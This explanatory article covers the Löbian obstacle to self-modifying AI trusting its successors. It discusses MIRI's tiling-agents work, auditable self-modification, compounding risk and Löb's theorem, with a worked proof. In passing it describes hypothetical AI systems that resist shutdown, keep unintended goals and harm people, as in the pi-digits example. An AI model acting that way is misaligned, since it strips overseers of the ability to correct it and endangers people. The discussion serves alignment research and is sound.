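# Auditable self-modification and the Löbian obstacle to trusting successor agents

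## What does it mean for an AI to modify itself and trust the result?

A self-modifying AI can rewrite the code it uses to make decisions. If a change makes the program better at its work, the new version may find further changes that the old one could not, and after enough rounds the running program may share very little with the one that people wrote and tested. In each round, something must decide whether to adopt the proposed change. Auditable self-modification is the idea that this decision should rest on a check that others can repeat. The Löbian obstacle arises in one mathematical model of the decision, in which an agent (a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) acts only on what it can prove. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, prevents such an agent from approving a successor that reasons as strongly as it does.

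The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did most of the work on the obstacle, mainly between 2011 and 2015. This work did not settle how an agent or a person can have good grounds for trusting a system whose future reasoning nobody can check in advance. Nor did it settle whether the obstacle hinders the auditing of real systems or arises only in one formal model of self-trust.

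### A program that replaces one of its own rules

Programming languages that let a running program inspect and alter its own machinery date back to the early 1980s. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) gives a small example using an interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs. In the interpreter's language, (+ 1 2) applies the operation + to 1 and 2 and gives 3. The expression (2 3 4) has no sensible result at first, since 2 is a number and not an operation. But the rule for applying one thing to others is stored in an ordinary memory cell, which the running program can overwrite. Amin's program replaces this rule with one under which a number in first place means "multiply". From then on, (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3.

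Amin's system rejects some proposals, such as one that would double every numerical result, so that (+ 1 2) returned 6. Each proposal must come with a proof that it is a "conservative extension", meaning roughly that it adds new behaviour and leaves the old results alone. No such proof exists for the doubling rule. The core of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, checks each proof before the change takes effect.

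Questions of trust are simpler if we treat self-modification as involving two programs, the one before the change and the one after, with the first program's last act being to replace itself with the second. A successor is any agent that another agent builds or turns itself into. Whether the successor overwrites its predecessor's memory or starts up on another machine makes little difference, because in both cases the predecessor has to judge what the new program will do. MIRI's researchers wanted agents to judge changes to themselves by the same rule as any other action in the world, a requirement they called the naturalistic principle. Counting two programs makes this requirement easy to state.

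Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who has continued the work, makes much the same point in *seeking collaborators* (2024). The predecessor and the successor are usually the same agent at different times, he writes, but the underlying question is when one intelligence can trust another. Researchers call the desired property tiling. An agent design tiles if an agent of that design can approve successors of the same design, which can approve theirs, without end.

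What counts as self-modification is partly a modelling choice. Demski compares two papers from the project in *understanding trust project update*, a January 2026 note. *Understanding Trust* treats self-modifying actions as a separate class with known, certain effects. *Communication & Trust* drops this class and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Under the second approach, a robot that rolls too close to a strong magnet has also modified itself, though unintentionally.

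### Same goal, sound reasoning, greater ability

Suppose that an AI that schedules railway repairs is considering a new version of itself. Trusting the new version could mean expecting it to keep aiming for safe and punctual trains, to reason correctly, so that when it concludes that a bridge will hold, the bridge will hold, or to do the job better. The new version could have one of these properties without the others. For example, it could reason correctly but pursue a different goal, or have the right goal but be wrong about the bridge.

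An agent's willingness to change its goals depends heavily on how it evaluates the future. A utility function scores possible outcomes. If the agent judges the future by the utility function it will have after the change, it can do well by adopting one that rates everything highly. An agent that uses its current function will usually see that a successor with other aims would bring about less of what it currently wants. Everitt and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and evaluates the future by its current utility function. The agent still has to determine whether a particular successor meets that standard.

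The literature on the Löbian obstacle is mostly about correct reasoning. Nik Weaver, a mathematician who attended a MIRI workshop on the subject, states the requirement most plainly in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013): before a machine changes its own code, it would want to be sure that any theorem it proves afterwards is true. Writers sometimes switch from goals to reasoning without saying so. The short wiki entry on tiling at LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this work appeared, opens with the question of whether later agents will keep similar goals, then bases trust on a proof that their conclusions will be true.

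In the formal model, the successor may act only after proving that the action achieves the goal, so the goal is built into its rule of action. If the predecessor can see that this rule is in place, the remaining question is whether the successor's proofs can be trusted. A real system whose goals are encoded somewhere in its learned parameters gives no such guarantee, so its goals remain in question however well it reasons.

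Greater ability makes the other two harder to check. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, in the abstract that accompanies MIRI's *New report* (2015), point out that an agent able to predict its smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. An agent therefore has to judge a smarter successor in general terms, by its design rather than its specific future actions. They call this the Vingean principle. They think it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but they use proof as the best available model of such abstract reasoning.

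A successor may be more able than its predecessor because it finds proofs faster from the same axioms, or because it uses stronger axioms and can prove things the predecessor never could. The Löbian obstacle appears even when the axioms are the same.

### Audit and self-certification

An audit here means a check that a proposed change keeps a stated property, made before anyone adopts the change and in a form that another party can repeat. Amin's interpreter performs such an audit. It requires a proof that old results survive before a new rule takes effect, and anyone with a copy of the checker can check that proof again. Amin separates the proposer of a change from the gate that admits it, so nobody has to trust the proposer, which may be a person, a language model or a blind search procedure.

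In self-certification, the agent relies on its own reasoning to conclude that its successor is fit to take over. It can also give its proof to an outsider to audit, but the agent and the outsider would have different grounds for accepting it. Someone who doubts the agent gains nothing from learning that it approves of its successor, and an outsider who checks the proof by their own standard may not need to know whether the agent trusts itself. The distinction is less clear if the system can also change the checker, as in Amin's design, where a change to one level's gate has to pass the gate on the level above.

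An audit also checks only the property that somebody wrote down. A rule that turned (2 3 4) into 25 instead of 24 would presumably also count as a conservative extension, since (2 3 4) had no earlier result to preserve. Whoever chose the property has to decide whether 24 is the right answer.

### Theories, proofs and truth

To say exactly what an agent can and cannot conclude about a successor, the MIRI researchers gave their agents formal theories to reason in. A formal theory consists of axioms, which are statements accepted at the start, and rules for deriving further statements. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, it must always be possible to decide mechanically whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step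 obeys the rules. A computer can therefore check a proof, even one that was very hard to find.

Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC come up often. PA is the standard theory of the whole numbers. A few of its axioms fix how counting, addition and multiplication work. The rest express induction, the principle that if 0 has some property, and the property always passes from a number to the next, then every number has it. PA has one induction axiom for every property its language can express, so it has infinitely many axioms, but a mechanical check can recognise them. ZFC, the usual axiom system for set theory, is much stronger than PA and more than sufficient for ordinary mathematics.

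A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so an agent that reasoned in one could prove any action safe.

A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. This is a stronger property than consistency, and an agent that acts on its proofs needs more than consistency. Weaver gives the example of a theory that is consistent but not sound, formed by adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA. If the new axiom produced a contradiction, PA would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic. The enlarged theory is therefore consistent, even though its new axiom is false. An agent that used this theory, with orders to raise an alarm on proving that arithmetic contains a contradiction, would raise the alarm at once without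 ever contradicting itself.

Gödel's theorem limits what a theory can prove about itself, but a different theory may prove more about it. For example, ZFC proves that PA is consistent.

All this assumes that a theory of numbers can express claims about proofs. Gödel made this possible by turning proofs into numbers. Suppose each symbol has a number, say 1 for "0" and 2 for "=". The formula 0=0 is then the sequence 1, 2, 1. Using these entries as powers of successive primes turns the sequence into a single number, which gives 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factoring 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so the same method gives every proof a number too. "Number x codes a proof of the formula with number y" then describes a relation between two numbers, like "x is divisible by y" but more complicated, and PA can settle whether it holds for any particular pair by calculation.

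For any statement φ (the Greek letter phi), "φ is provable" then means that some number codes a proof of φ. This is usually written □φ. Provability depends on the theory, so a subscript names the theory when it could be unclear, as in □_PA φ.

φ may be a claim about prime numbers, but □φ is the claim that a proof of φ exists. Whenever PA proves φ, it also proves □φ, because the proof of φ can be checked within PA. The other direction is □φ → φ, "if φ is provable, then φ". The collection of all such statements, one for each φ, is called the soundness schema, and it expresses within a theory that the theory's own proofs can be trusted. Consistency is the case where φ is "0=1". The statement then amounts to "there is no proof of 0=1", which Gödel showed that a consistent theory cannot prove about itself. Löb's theorem covers the other instances of the schema.

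### A proof in hand and a proof on report

Weaver illustrates the problem with a machine, M, which may take an action once it has verified some statement φ. Suppose φ is the claim that a circuit has no dangerous state, and the action is switching the circuit on. To save time, M builds an assistant, M′, which searches for proofs in the same theory that M uses. M′ then reports that it has proved φ.

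M cannot switch the circuit on from the report alone, because its licence requires φ and the report says only that φ is provable (□φ). Inferring φ from □φ requires an instance of the soundness schema, which M does not have. M can instead ask for the proof and check it line by line. Every line is an axiom M already accepts or follows by a rule M already uses, so at the end M has its own proof of φ and may act. It does not have to assume that its theory is reliable in general. Strangely, M has to carry out the check even though it already knows the result.

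The same thing can happen without an assistant. M may find a short proof that a proof of φ exists, when the proof itself would be astronomically long. The logician Raymond Smullyan called reasoners roughly like this "modest", and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) takes up the term. Modest agents are confident in the particular beliefs they have proved but not in their beliefs in general.

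The problem is easy to fix for a single report, because the designers, who do trust the theory, can program M to treat □φ as permitting whatever φ permits. Weaver accepts this fix for single reports, but it is not enough when M wants to give M′ control of the switch, so that M′ decides which circuits are safe and turns them on. The proofs M′ will act on do not exist yet, so M cannot check them line by line. M would have to affirm in advance that every judgement M′ might ever make is correct, and it cannot work through those judgements one at a time without doing all of its successor's thinking.

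Weaver mentions one way to avoid this position, which is to let the second agent think but never act, so that each proof comes back to M before anything happens. For a machine that rewrites itself, that could mean making it unable to change some parts of its own code.

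## Why was a self-improving AI expected to need proof about its successors?

Weaver's machine M has to trust its assistant once, when it hands over the switch. MIRI's researchers considered an AI that would hand over control many times, with each successor designing the next, until the result was far more capable than anything people could have written themselves. They argued that only something like mathematical proof could justify trust across so many handovers. They assumed that an AI would reach superintelligence (intelligence well beyond that of any human) by redesigning itself many times in a row, that a goal lost along the way would stay lost, and that tests could not show in advance how a much smarter system would behave.

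### An AI that does its own engineering

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that once a machine could improve its own intelligence, each improvement would help it find more, and it would soon be far more intelligent than any person (recounted by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). In a 2013 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein called this "intelligence explosion" the basis of MIRI's research. Much of the argument that follows would not apply to an AI that never rewrote itself.

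Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had addressed self-modification some years earlier in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a book chapter he first circulated as a draft (Yudkowsky, 2006). People often told him that a safe AI was impossible because any sufficiently powerful AI could rewrite its own code and break any constraints its builders had put there. He replied that being able to change its goals doesn't give an AI a reason to change them. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. Everitt and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion about agents that judge the future by their current utility function.

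But an agent that wants to keep its goal can still damage it by accident, and the damage would probably last, because the agent would judge all further changes by the damaged goal. Fallenstein's example is a computer whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of π as possible. It would have a use for the atoms in human bodies, and it would treat anyone who tried to stop it as a threat. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, make the general point that agents have an incentive by default to preserve their preferences, even those their programmers never intended.

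By 2011 Yudkowsky had turned the worry about accidents into a technical problem. According to the online post *AI reflection problem*, his talk at that year's Singularity Summit was largely about how an AI could prove things about its own proofs, and modify itself based on them, without losing some of its ability to modify itself further.

### A million small risks

Suppose that each change has a one-in-a-million chance of damaging the goal, and that the failures are independent, so that the outcome of one change tells us nothing about the next. The chance that a million changes all go well is then

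(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37,

or about 37%. More generally, if there are n changes and each has a small risk p, the chance of no failure is about e^(−np), where np is the average number of failures to expect. For a 99% chance of no failure, np has to be about 0.01. With a million changes, that means a risk of about one in a hundred million per change. Fallenstein spoke of billions of rewrites. For one billion, the same calculation gives one in a hundred billion, which is the figure that she told Muehlhauser would be sufficient.

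Nobody in this debate had good evidence that an AI would need so many changes. Jonah Sinick, a mathematician who commented on an early draft of the project's paper on tiling agents, compared its model to lengthening your arms by grafting on slivers of tissue one at a time. He thought an AI would do something much closer to growing a pair of long arms in a laboratory and attaching them in a single operation. Yudkowsky replied that some changes would be large, but that there might be many gains from small ones, and that an AI should be free to make them without special treatment. That is a reason to want a design that can survive many small changes, but it doesn't show that an AI would have to make them. If a hundred large changes were enough, a risk of one in ten thousand per change would give the same 99%. But a change that replaces most of a design is presumably harder to judge than one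 that replaces a sorting routine, so making fewer changes would not necessarily reduce the total risk.

The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose instead that one program checks every change, and that it has a one-in-a-million chance of having a flaw that lets a harmful change through every time. If it has no flaw, nothing goes wrong. Each change still has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, but the chance that all million go well is now 99.9999%, because they all depend on whether the checker has that one flaw. If the checker had a one-in-a-hundred chance of being flawed, the chance that every change goes well would be 99%, whether there were a million changes or a billion.

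Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, had something like this in mind when he said he would first try a martingale rather than mathematical logic. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and cannot borrow has at most a 1% chance of reaching £100, however long the game lasts. If someone found a measure of an AI's drift from its goal that behaved this way, they could limit the total risk over any number of changes, even though each change carried some risk.

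Fallenstein answered that this allows slightly larger risks in certain circumstances, but most changes would still have to be extremely safe. She is right if we mean the risk of each change given that all the earlier ones went well. For a 99% chance of getting through a million changes, those risks must still average about one in a hundred million. But nobody has to establish them one at a time, because evidence that the shared checker is sound lowers the risk of every change.

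When Yudkowsky introduced the draft on tiling agents in 2013, he argued for proof as a way to stop each change an AI made to itself from adding an independent risk of catastrophe. He denied that the aim was a feeling of absolute safety. If a theory's axioms are true, the millionth correct proof in it is as reliable as the first. The remaining risks lie mostly in the axioms, the program that checks the proofs and the property being proved. People can examine these before the first change, though a mistake in any of them could affect every later version.

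It also helps if people can undo changes. If each change still has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, but overseers catch 99% of failures and restore the previous version in time, the risk of a lasting failure falls to one in a hundred million per change. A million changes then again have a 99% chance of ending well. Soares and Fallenstein accept that correcting a present-day AI system simply involves shutting it down and changing its code. They expected this to become harder with a smarter system, which could acquire new hardware, create other agents and resist being switched off. The compounding argument is therefore strongest for failures that nobody notices until the new version can prevent a return to the old one.

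### Approving moves that nobody has seen

Failure rates as low as one in a hundred million are very hard to establish by testing. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, someone would need about 300 million independent trials without a failure, under conditions that resemble real use. Fallenstein thought the trials could not resemble real use, because a rewrite that an AI considers early on must still have the intended results once the AI is superintelligent and has spread through the solar system. Nobody can simulate that without already having comparable resources.

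Soares and Fallenstein give a small example of how far real behaviour can depart from a test. In 2002 Bird and Layzell described a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection. Its task was to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Its design used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would not have found this solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant.

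The example is also a problem for proof, since a proof about an idealised circuit would have left out the nearby computers too. Fallenstein proposed that the AI prove a program has some property when it runs on an ideal computer, then use error correction and probability to argue that the real computer is close enough to the ideal one. This deals with a cosmic ray that hits a transistor. It helps less if the program acts correctly on a mistaken description of the world outside the computer, but Fallenstein did not expect the AI to rely on logic there in any case.

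According to the Vingean principle, a predecessor cannot work out everything that a smarter successor would do, so it cannot use such predictions in place of tests and abstract arguments. Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff named the principle after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict the behaviour of smarter minds. The predecessor can still simulate a few cases, but a complete simulation would amount to running the successor to decide whether it is safe to run.

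Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the alternative with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did not know which moves it would play or how Kasparov would reply. But they approved the design because they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game, which gave them good reason to believe that it would look for winning moves and be good at finding them.

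Deep Blue was much easier to approve than a successor would be. Its programmers had an exact definition of winning and could watch it play as many practice games as they liked. If they had misjudged it, the worst outcome was a lost match.

In the formal work, the principle becomes a rule about how a predecessor should refer to its successor's actions. Arbital states the rule in terms of quantifiers, the logical terms for "every" and "some". A predecessor may try to prove that every action the successor takes will achieve the goal, but it should not have to prove first that the successor will turn left at noon and then that turning left at noon is safe. Weaver's M needed the same kind of general conclusion about M′.

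### Proofs about chips

Engineers already reach general conclusions of this kind about computer chips. Yudkowsky points out that no method can determine, for an arbitrary program, whether it multiplies numbers correctly. Chips nevertheless multiply reliably, because engineers choose designs they can understand. Similarly, a civil engineer can design a bridge to carry 30-ton vehicles, with a margin for error, without knowing the strength of every possible structure.

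Yudkowsky's main example is a chip with 155 million transistors, which the manufacturer cannot patch after selling it. To prove such a chip correct, an engineer chooses the next intermediate result, a complex program finds a formal proof of it, and a simple program checks each step. Yudkowsky argued that neither people nor machines could do this alone, because people would miss errors in a proof with ten billion steps, and theorem-proving programs would have exponentially many possible next steps, too many to search. But a proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten once the simple program has checked it. He suggested that an AI might combine the human and machine abilities, inventing large changes to its own code and verifying them with the same reliability. This was one way its goals might remain "knowably stable" through many changes.

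Soares and Fallenstein also give the example of autopilot software, where people have often used formal logic because the software must be extremely reliable. They thought an AI might reason less exactly about most things and reserve something like formal verification for dangerous changes to itself.

In the interview, Muehlhauser pointed out that formal verification scales badly, partly because it takes a lot of computation and partly because people need many hours to specify correctly what a complicated system should do. Engineers today usually apply it only to small, critical components. Fallenstein expected future AIs to do better, since they would not tire of long chains of dull intermediate results and could have mathematical intuitions that translate easily into formal proofs. She expected them to prove theorems about all of their own parts, though not always strong ones. An image-processing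 algorithm can recover from a mistake, so it might be enough to prove that it always finishes within a certain number of steps. The code that checks future rewrites would need a much stronger guarantee.

A proof needs an exact statement to prove. Multiplication has an exact definition that a chip can be checked against, but nobody has an exact definition of a good outcome for humanity. Yudkowsky separates two ways an attempt to build a safe AI could fail. In a technical failure, the code does not work as its programmers think it does. In a philosophical failure, the code works as intended, but its programmers intended the wrong thing. Proof helps with technical failures, but after a philosophical failure, a perfect chain of proofs would preserve the wrong goal through a million changes and might make it harder to correct. Soares and Fallenstein list the choice of goal and tolerance of human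 error as separate research problems, so they did not expect proofs about successors to solve either.

### Beginning with a small system

The argument for proof was part of a plan for building advanced AI. Soares and Fallenstein thought people would probably never specify a superintelligence directly, but would build a more modest, generally intelligent system that would then create a superintelligence or become one. The safety of the result would depend on how well that first system reasoned about its successors, so Soares and Fallenstein gave priority to the theory needed for a "minimal reliable generally intelligent system". If its builders understood it well enough to trust its research, it could take over some of the remaining work on designing safer systems.

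MIRI did not see this only as advice for others. Asked what the organisation was working on and why, Yudkowsky answered in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem of friendly AI on its own, so the mission was to go and do it. (Open Philanthropy is a grant-making organisation.)

The plan relies on a kind of induction. The builders check that the first AI is safe and that it will build only safe successors that do the same. If they are right, every later AI is safe too. Fallenstein later illustrated this with the millionth AI in a sequence. The designers of the first AI could not understand the millionth, which would use principles that only its immediate predecessors had discovered, so they would have to trust it because of how it came to exist. The first AI would not understand the millionth either,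 so it would need to be able to reason the same way about its own successors. Fallenstein gave this as the reason for MIRI's interest in the Löbian obstacle.

None of these researchers had such an AI to study. Soares and Fallenstein defended starting with theory by comparing their position with the early history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move in the way that each step of a calculation determines the next. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible games. No computer could complete this search, but the idea showed what practical chess programs should approximate. Yudkowsky made a similar comparison when he introduced the tiling draft, arguing that a person who could not say how to play perfect chess even with unlimited computing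 power would have little hope of building Deep Blue.

This supports using idealised models in general, but it does not show that agents acting on proofs are the right idealisation of a self-improving AI, in the way that game trees were right for chess. Fallenstein told Muehlhauser that the work might turn out to be a dead end, but she feared that too little time would remain if researchers waited until they understood how advanced AI would work.

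### Could careful judgement be enough?

People constantly trust one another, and their own future selves, without formal proof. Steinhardt thought this counted against the whole approach. He asked why an AI's reasoning about its successors should be so different, since humans predict their own and others' behavior with at least some reliability.

Fallenstein and Muehlhauser replied that the changes people go through are too small to tell us much about self-modification. Muehlhauser had gone from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism, which greatly changed how he handled evidence and argument, but as far as anyone knows his brain kept using the same basic learning algorithm. Fallenstein added that people may switch between environmentalism and its opposite, but they do not come to believe that morality requires all everyday tools to be triangular. A mind that rebuilt its whole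 architecture might change in ways as strange as that. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats ordinary human life as proof that self-modification is safe, but it does not settle whether careful informal reasoning would fail over a long series of deeper changes.

After the interview appeared, Fallenstein put that question to Steinhardt in an online discussion. The example was a whole-brain emulation of Steinhardt, a computer program that reproduces the workings of his brain in enough detail to think as he does. The emulation wants to become superintelligent while keeping its values, so that it can save the world. It tries to make billions of changes to itself, most of them small, and uses careful but imperfect human reasoning to decide which are safe.

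Fallenstein expected one of two outcomes. The emulation might go ahead with the changes and either end up with very different values or stop working. Alternatively, it might work out how confident it needed to be in each change, realise that ordinary reasoning could not make it that confident, and give up on making a billion of them. The only way she knew for it to become confident enough in most of the changes was to use formally verified proofs. But she said that a convincing case to the contrary would make her more inclined to think that the obstacle mattered less in practice.

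Steinhardt did not try to make that case, because he did not think emulations were the main point of disagreement. He found the argument for studying Löb's theorem too abstract, and the concrete examples he knew, from his own work on AI and verification and from colleagues who analyse programs, counted against it. He described one way an AI might replace the part of its code that chooses actions, if it needed to show that from some point onwards the new version would always achieve higher utility than the old. He suspected that no general procedure could settle this for every possible replacement, but the AI can pick a replacement that is easy to analyse. It could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and list every move between groups that might occur, including some that never will. A computer can check a finite system like this completely. Failing that, the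 AI could require every proposed change to come with a proof that it is safe.

Fallenstein answered that MIRI's work began with this last rule. The researchers were worried about a program that creates a program that creates another, which then learns about the world, rather than about safe changes that might have no proof. To approve the first program, an AI would have to conclude that the later ones will reason correctly about programs that do not exist yet, and Steinhardt's method did not obviously extend to that.

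Fallenstein also guessed that they disagreed because Steinhardt thought that, even if human reasoning was not reliable enough for the task, its existence made it likely that some similar kind of reasoning was, and that this kind would not run into Löb's theorem. Steinhardt agreed that this was essentially his view, with some hedges. Fallenstein thought it possible but not very likely, and asked how anyone would find such a form of reasoning. Steinhardt could not point to a system that had kept its goals through a long series of deep changes, and Fallenstein admitted that she could not write down a realistic self-rewriting AI that ran into the obstacle, because she could not write down any realistic AI of that generality.

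## How does Löb's theorem stop an agent from trusting its equal?

Suppose an agent acts only on proofs and wants to hand control to a successor that reasons in the same formal theory. It must first conclude that whatever the successor proves will be true. This requires the soundness schema (the statements □φ → φ, "if φ is provable, then φ") for the agent's own theory. By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory can prove □φ → φ about itself only when it already proves φ. The agent therefore cannot use the schema to trust the successor's proofs of statements the agent has not yet proved.

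### Löb's answer to Henkin

The theorem came out of a puzzle about self-reference. Gödel had constructed a sentence that means "I am not provable", and had shown that PA cannot prove it, which makes it true. In 1952, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that means "I am provable". It could be true and provable, or false and unprovable, and neither possibility is obviously contradictory. Martin Löb answered three years later that such a sentence is always provable. He derived this from a more general result:

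If a theory T, at least as strong as PA, proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Here □φ means that T proves φ. When T is PA and φ is Henkin's sentence, PA proves that φ is equivalent to □φ. PA therefore proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it also proves φ.

The converse is trivial, because anyone who has proved φ can add "if φ is provable" in front of it. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only when it also proves φ. This is surprising because the conditional only rules out a misleading proof, which PA might be expected to do even for a statement it cannot settle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open at the time. Someone who doesn't know whether the hypothesis is true may still want to say that if it is provable, it is true. But anyone who proved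 that conditional in PA could turn the proof into a PA proof of the hypothesis itself.

### The proof

Löb's argument uses three properties of provability. They hold for PA and for the stronger theories that matter here:

- *Checking.* If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- *Combining.* T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ, one more line gives a proof of ψ.
- *Checking from within.* T proves □φ → □□φ. This is the checking property again, but now as a statement that T itself can prove.

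The argument also needs a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". In symbols, T proves L ↔ (□L → φ), where ↔ means that each side implies the other.

L cannot contain itself, but it can contain a calculation whose result is L's own code number. If a formula with a blank in it has number n, filling the blank with n gives a sentence, whose number we can call e(n). A computer could calculate e(n), so T can express it. Now let β be the formula "if the sentence with number e(…) is provable, then φ", and let b be its number. L is the sentence we get by filling β's blank with b, so it means "if the sentence with number e(b) is provable, then φ". By definition, e(b) is the number of the sentence we get by filling β's blank with b, so it is L's own number.

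Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. T then proves each of the following lines.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | how we built L |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | checking, applied to line 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | combining, applied to line 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | combining, applied to line 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | checking from within |
| 6 | □L → □φ | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | the assumption |
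| 8 | □L → φ | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | line 8, and how we built L |
| 10 | □L | checking, applied to line 9 |
| 11 | φ | lines 8 and 10 |

Lines 1 to 6 hold for any φ, including false ones. They show only that a proof of L would lead to a proof of φ. The proof uses the assumption once, at line 7, and the remaining four lines turn it into a proof of φ.

An everyday version of the argument uses the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." If we suppose the sentence is true, then both the conditional and its "if" part hold, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is what the sentence means, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists.

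In English we can blame the word "true", which causes trouble when a sentence applies it to itself. L mentions provability instead of truth, and Gödel's numbering turns provability into an ordinary relation between numbers, so there is nothing wrong with L. That leaves only line 7 to reject, the step from "φ is provable" to φ.

The step from □φ to φ is correct for PA, but PA cannot prove this in general, because □φ means only that some number codes a proof of φ. PA's axioms are true of the whole numbers, but they are also true of certain larger structures, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. In such a structure, an extra number can satisfy the formula for "codes a proof of φ" even though no finite proof of φ exists, so φ does not always follow from □φ. This problem does not arise when Weaver's machine M has an actual proof, because an ordinary number codes that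 proof.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is a contradiction such as 0=1. The conditional □φ → φ then means that T is consistent, so if T proves its own consistency, it also proves 0=1.

Conversely, we can derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's, as the online post *A Proof of Löb's Theorem using Computability Theory* does. Suppose that PA proves □φ → φ, and add "not φ" to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that φ is not provable in PA. This is the same as proving that PA together with "not φ" is consistent, because PA would contradict "not φ" only if it proved φ. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "not φ" to PA leads to a contradiction, PA proves φ.

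### Two agents with one theory

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, turned this theorem into a problem about agents. They refined the work at two MIRI workshops, the first with Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano. In their deliberately simple model, an agent, A1, has a goal G and may build a successor, A0, with the same goal. If neither agent acts, the world stays in a harmless default state. Each agent may act only after proving that the result will be either G or the default.

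Let S(b) stand for "if A0 takes action b, the result is G or the default". A0's rule is that it may take action b only if it has proved S(b). A1 follows the same rule, and building A0 is one of the actions open to it. So A1 has to prove that whatever A0 does will lead to G or the default. It can read A0's code, and it might reason like this:

1. Suppose that A0 takes some action b.
2. A0's code allows an action only after a proof, so S(b) is provable in A0's theory. In symbols, □S(b).
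3. Therefore S(b).
4. A0 takes action b, so the result is G or the default.

If A0 takes no action, the default remains. A1 would then have covered every possibility and could build A0. This would not show that A0 is useful, since a successor that never acts would also pass.

A1 can establish line 2 from A0's code alone, by verifying that A0's motors stay off until a checker accepts a proof. The problem is line 3, where A1 infers "this action is safe" from "A0 proved that this action is safe". This inference requires □S(b) → S(b), an instance of the soundness schema for A0's theory. If A0 uses the same theory as A1, then by Löb's theorem A1 can prove this instance only if it can prove S(b) directly. A1 would therefore need its own proof that b is safe, or that A0 will never take action b, and knowing that A0 acts only on proofs would not help.

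Giving A0 a stronger theory does not help. If A1 could prove that A0's theory is sound and that it proves everything A1's theory proves, then A1 could prove its own theory sound. A1 cannot do this unless its theory is inconsistent.

### Two registers

Suppose the goal is for two memory registers to hold numbers that add up to 8 and multiply to 12. A1 can achieve this itself by trying 2 and 6, proving that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, and writing 2 and 6 to the registers.

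A1 could instead build A0 and leave the search to it. A0 will look for numbers x and y, prove that x + y = 8 and x × y = 12, and only then write them. If A1 approved A0 by working out that A0 will write 2 and 6 and checking those numbers, A1 would have solved the problem itself, and A0 would have nothing left to do. Under the Vingean principle, A1 should be able to reason about whatever pair A0 finds without predicting which one.

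A1 knows that A0 will have a proof that the pair is correct. To conclude that the pair is correct, A1 needs the statement that, for all x and y, if T proves that x + y = 8 and x × y = 12, then x + y = 8 and x × y = 12. If T proved this statement, it would prove the case where x = 1 and y = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 1 + 1 = 8. Any theory that proves this statement about itself is therefore inconsistent, even though the statement looks harmless.

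For a goal this simple, A1 can avoid the obstacle by giving A0 a few extra lines of code that check the two numbers and let A0 write them only if their sum is 8 and their product is 12. A1 can then prove from the code that any pair A0 writes will be correct, whether or not A0's proofs are reliable. The obstacle returns when no quick calculation can test whether an action achieves the goal. For example, a computer that schedules bridge repairs cannot first load the bridge with every train of the next fifty years.

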